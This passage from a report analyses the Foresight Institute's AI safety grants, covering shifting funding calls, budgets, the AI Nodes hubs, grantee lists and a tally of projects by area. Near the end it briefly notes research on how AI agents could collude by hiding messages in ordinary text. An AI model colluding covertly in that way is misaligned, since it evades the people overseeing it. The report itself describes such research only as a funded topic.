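The best reply is that Foresight was paying for tools, which researchers can finish long before anyone emulates a brain. Kohman can publish a protocol and Kortshagen and Boyden can test their nanoparticles in animals within three years. One neurotechnology grantee, Maximillian Schons, delivered quickly. He was starting a report on human brain emulation with two colleagues in January 2025, according to Foresight Institute's *Jan 2025 New Bio Nano Grants Vision Weekend Feynman Prizes Winners* (2025), and it was out by late November, according to the institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*. Foresight also points out that the cost of connectomics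 has fallen, and the programme openly seeks speculative projects, most of which will presumably fail.

This answers the objection about deliverables. Foresight can also pay for larger projects in stages and stop if the grantee misses a milestone. But a finished protocol is not yet an advance in AI safety, and a report that reviews existing research is weak evidence of how fast laboratory work will go.

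Foresight's appetite for risk justifies funding a technique that may not work, but not one that works perfectly and contributes to an emulation ten years after AGI. A defender could count uncertainty about AGI's arrival date as part of that risk, which would make the grants a hedge against AGI taking longer than expected. That is reasonable to fund, but an odd choice for a programme whose stated rationale is that timelines are shortening.

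The reply is most convincing for Kortshagen and Boyden. Clearer images of living brains would supply data for lo-fi emulations and interfaces, neither of which needs a complete map. Douglas could also finish in time, but it is unclear whether imitating the brain's wiring would make an AI safer or only more capable. Kohman and Shiu depend much more on full emulation arriving soon.

None of the four neurotechnology projects announced in 2025 would itself build a lo-fi emulation, which Foresight had requested since 2023. Foresight promised decisions within eight to twelve weeks of each deadline, so the July grants probably came from the March 31 round. That round closed before Foresight published the narrower calls, so the grants don't show that it ignored its new preference for quick, practical work.

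### The third-quarter notice

The narrower calls had little time to influence the grants. The first deadline after Foresight published them was June 30, and by autumn it had announced on its main grants page that it was "shifting the focus" of the programme. It said it would fund "only a small number of exceptional projects" in the third-quarter round, due September 30. Decisions might take longer than usual, and Foresight might return to other strong applications later.

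The Foresight Institute put the same notice on its security and neurotechnology calls, so the restriction was not aimed at the slow brain research. Both pages still advertised $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year. Foresight gave no reason for the change and did not describe the new focus until November, when it told applicants that the areas would stay "largely the same" but it would now favour projects using AI as their main tool.

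## The move to AI Nodes and the full list of grantees, October 2025 to 2026

The change Foresight had signalled in autumn 2025 was a move to physical hubs. In a November 2025 newsletter, *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*, the institute announced two AI Nodes, to open in early 2026, and tied all its grants to them. Each Node would combine grant money with offices, events and computing power. People could also apply for a desk or computing power without a grant.

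The Foresight Institute said in its launch post that it wanted AI to speed up science "without locking in centralized power structures". It worried that computing power, talent and decisions about AI were becoming concentrated in a few places, and hoped that a network of independent hubs would offer an alternative. Two shared offices won't do much to offset companies that build their own data centres. A likelier benefit is that grantees who work side by side will help each other, which Foresight itself describes as the main value of the Nodes.

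### Less money for more subjects

By June 2026 the Foresight Institute was offering about $3 million a year, down from between $4.5 million and $5.5 million. Most grants were between $10,000 and $100,000. The new budget was closer to what Foresight could afford. According to Foresight's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026), it ended 2024 with $1,595,976 available for general spending, excluding cryptocurrency, and another $1.4 million that donors had reserved for AI safety. These total about $3 million, though the general money also has to pay for salaries and events.

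The smaller budget had to cover seven focus areas instead of four: security, private AI, cooperative AI, AI for science and forecasting, neurotechnology, longevity biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. Foresight had previously supported the last two through separate grants of around $10,000, advertised in *Fast Grants in Longevity Biotechnology & Molecular Nanotechnology*. Under the new programme, it exempted both areas from the AI safety criteria and gave them smaller grants than the others. Some of the $3 million was therefore meant for work that need not make AI safer, so AI safety funding probably fell by more than the difference between the two budgets. Foresight's named funders include 100 Plus Capital, which invests in longevity, so donors' interests may have contributed to the merger.

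Foresight strongly preferred people who would work at a hub, and accepted "funding-only" projects only in exceptional cases. This suits programmers, who can work almost anywhere, but is awkward for a neuroscientist whose microscopes and animals are in Minnesota. In 2024, 41 percent of Foresight's grant money went to recipients outside the United States, and the Berlin Node is probably convenient for only some of them. Foresight later let applicants also qualify by visiting a Node for a "sprint", a short period of intensive work. It also added a partner hub in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI.

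### The October 2026 call

For the 31 October 2026 deadline, the Foresight Institute replaced the seven areas with three broader themes. The first was local compute, meaning computers that individuals or communities own and physically control. Foresight hoped these would give people some independence as AI becomes more powerful.

Under coordination and accountability, Foresight asked for better ways for people and AI systems to work together, and for independent institutions that can assess AI risk. One of its suggestions was insurance. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to measure the danger and charge careless developers more. This could work for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay out after the kind of catastrophe Foresight most wants to prevent.

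The remaining theme, AI-first science, covered automated nanotechnology, whole brain emulation and several kinds of ambitious biology, including biostasis, which means preserving a body or brain for possible revival.

Typical grants were now $30,000 to $100,000. In June, Foresight had given its larger grants to the AI safety areas. In October, it planned smaller grants for human empowerment and for AI insurance and governance, and larger grants for all other areas. A nanotechnology project could therefore expect a larger grant than one on assessing AI risk.

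The October criteria included reducing existential risk from AI, with no exemption for biology or nanotechnology. Read literally, they would require a biostasis applicant to explain how their work makes AI less dangerous. Foresight may not have intended this. It also issued a separate request for each theme, according to Foresight Institute's *Grants*, and those requests may set different terms.

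Foresight also began to require open-source results, which it had only preferred in June. The rule fits its wish to spread control of AI more widely, but it would be a problem for some security research because attackers could also use the published tools.

By 29 November 2026, the Foresight Institute had not named any recipients from this call on its grant page. It expected the review to take about three months, so decisions would come around the end of January 2027.

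### What became of the original areas

| Original area | AI Nodes area from November 2025 | Closest theme in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and cryptography | AI for Security; Private AI | Local compute |
| Multipolar scenarios | Decentralized & Cooperative AI | Coordination and accountability |
| Neurotechnology | AI for Neuro, Brain-Computer Interfaces & Whole Brain Emulation | AI-first science |
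| Automated research and forecasting | AI for Science & Epistemics | No theme of its own |
| None (separate small grants) | AI for Longevity Biotechnology; AI for Molecular Nanotechnology | AI-first science |

Security changed the most. Foresight first split it into two areas, defending computer systems and protecting privacy. Local compute continues part of the privacy work, because people who run AI on their own machines don't have to send their data to a company. But the October themes did not include finding software weaknesses or proving that code is secure. Foresight wrote that other areas mattered too, and that it had picked largely neglected ones it was especially suited to fund. It may have concluded that AI security now had enough other funders. Foresight still listed security among its grant subjects that month, so the area could return.

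Foresight now prefers AI-driven projects in every area, so automated research has become more a method than a subject. A project that automates brain mapping, for example, would count as neurotechnology. A tally of grants by subject will therefore show little automated research in the later rounds, even if Foresight funds more of it than before.

Whole brain emulation was missing from the mid-2025 requests but returned a few months later in the title of an area. The rationale for neurotechnology had also changed. In 2023 the Foresight Institute wanted the field to produce "human-aligned software intelligence", while under the Nodes programme it valued the field for improving humanity's "defensive position" as AI advances.

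### Three versions of the grantee list

In November 2025 the Foresight Institute listed 17 grantees. By June 2026 the list had grown to 37, all marked as previously funded. Foresight had removed Toby Pilditch and Isaak Freeman and added 22 others. In October 2026 it listed 30 previous grantees and six current ones. Ten of those 30 had been on the June list, and four recipients appear on all three lists: Florian Tramèr, OpenMined, Benjamin Wilson and MATS Research.

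Saved copies of Foresight's October page may contain only the first batch of grantees. The page has filters for node, category and year, and it lists exactly 30 names, as one would expect from a page that loads its entries in batches. The shorter list therefore doesn't mean that Foresight removed 27 grantees over the summer.

The list also lags behind the grants. Foresight announced grants to Dawn Song, Adam Binksmith and Zhonghao He in July 2025, but none of them was on the list that November. A name that first appears in June 2026 may therefore belong to a much older grant. The grantee listed for some projects also changes. For the grant that Uwe Kortshagen and Ed Boyden shared, the June list names only Kortshagen and the October list names only Boyden.

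The three lists combined have 65 entries, made up of 59 previous grantees and six current ones, who are Jeremy Leitz, Sagar Khavnekar, Richard Csaky, Patricia Craja, Julian Fleck and Jasmine Li. These six were on the page before the October deadline, so they must have applied in an earlier round. If each received $100,000, they would account for a fifth of a $3 million budget. Either Foresight has spent much less than it planned or the list is missing people.

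The October list helps explain the 2024 tax return. It includes Adam Gleave of FAR AI, which received $107,110 according to Siviq, and two neuroscientists at the University of Pennsylvania, Konrad Kording and Eva Dyer, either of whom could account for the university's $100,000. These two matches raise the share of the year's grant money that fits a listed name from 17 percent to 31 percent.

### New names, few projects

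For most of the new names, the best available evidence of what a grant paid for is what the recipient usually works on.

Florian Tramèr runs a computer security laboratory at ETH Zurich and studies how language models behave under attack, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*. Tramèr's CV lists the Foresight grant under 2024 without a title. The grant may have funded Foresight's undated project on cryptographic defences for AI, but this is only a guess. The CV lists six grants for 2024, including ones from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, so Tramèr had other funders, although this particular project may not have.

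Gernot Heiser, of UNSW Sydney, is known for seL4, an operating system kernel whose code is mathematically proven to do what its designers specified. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's other software, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole computer. A grant for seL4 would fit Foresight's mid-2025 request for provably secure systems almost exactly, but Heiser's grant may have funded other work. OpenMined's grant is easier to interpret because Foresight has described the group's work with the British government.

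Three of the other new grantees may be funded for multi-agent work, judging by their backgrounds. Christian Schroeder de Witt, at Oxford, has studied how AI agents could collude by hiding messages in ordinary text, a danger Foresight has named since 2023. Ariel Procaccia, at Harvard, works on the mathematics of voting and fair division, which is useful for designing rules that groups of people or AI agents will accept. Chandler Smith is affiliated with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also funds multi-agent research.

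In neurotechnology, Andrew Payne leads E11 Bio, which develops cheaper methods for mapping connections between neurons. Kording uses computation to study how brains work. Payne's field is closer to full emulation, while Kording's could contribute to emulation, brain-inspired AI or the analysis of brain recordings.

The brain emulation report that Foresight funded has five authors, including Maximilian Schons and Isaak Freeman. Both appeared on the November 2025 list, so their two entries probably refer to one project. None of the new names clearly belongs to automated research and forecasting. The grant that Foresight described for Binksmith's organisation, AI Digest, was for AI Village, which counts as multi-agent work rather than forecasting.

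### The tally

Foresight has described 20 projects clearly enough to sort: the 18 it announced in 2024 and 2025, the OpenMined work and the brain emulation report. These account for 14 of the 65 entries on the lists. The table sorts the other 51 by the recipient's field where that field points to a single area. This is weaker evidence than a project description, so the table keeps the two counts separate. Longevity and nanotechnology have their own row because Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* leaves them out of its description of the AI safety grants.

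| Area | Described projects | Other listed names, placed by field |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | 6 (1 doubtful) | 5: Dyer, Kording, Payne, Talmo Pereira, Blake Richards |
| Multi-agent scenarios | 6 (1 doubtful) | 3: Procaccia, Schroeder de Witt, Smith |
| Security, including privacy | 5 (1 doubtful) | 7: Naomi Brockwell, Heiser, Georgios Kaissis, Mark Miller, Lisa Thiergart, Tramèr, Mayank Varia |
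| Automated research and forecasting | 3 | 0 |
| Longevity and nanotechnology | 0 | 4: Manuel Collado, Brent James Fielden, Mark Hamalainen, Chiara Herzog |
| Unclear | 0 | 32 |

The count leaves out a few undated projects on Foresight's website because their recipients may already be among the 51 names. Eight of the 20 projects, including Richard Mallah's multi-agent platform, have no recipient on any of the three lists.

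The unclear row is large partly because many researchers work across several areas. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, for example, applies game theory to security, so a grant to him could belong to either area. Some organisations also do many kinds of AI safety work, such as MATS Research, which trains new researchers, and the Center for AI Safety, where Dan Hendrycks works. Three entries from East America Science may be one project or three.

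The March 2025 batch was split evenly between neurotechnology and automated research, with no security or multi-agent projects. Of the 20 described projects in the full list, however, 11 are on security or multi-agent work and only three are on automated research, all from the March batch.

The top three areas are too close to rank reliably. Neurotechnology and multi-agent work have the same number of described projects, and security has one fewer. Adding the names placed by field puts security first with 12, neurotechnology second with 11 and multi-agent work third with nine. The order could change if Foresight disclosed what a handful of the 32 unclear grants paid for.

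Automation has the fewest projects, but a single large grant could have given it more money than neurotechnology. At the first-round average of $44,000, the six neurotechnology projects would have received $264,000 in total. One of the three automation projects would have exceeded that alone if it received over $300,000, the top of the range given in Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025).

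The number of grants will probably become a better guide to Foresight's spending, because grant sizes are becoming more similar. In the October 2026 call, the largest typical grant is little more than three times the smallest, whereas the largest earlier grant was at least 30 times the smallest.
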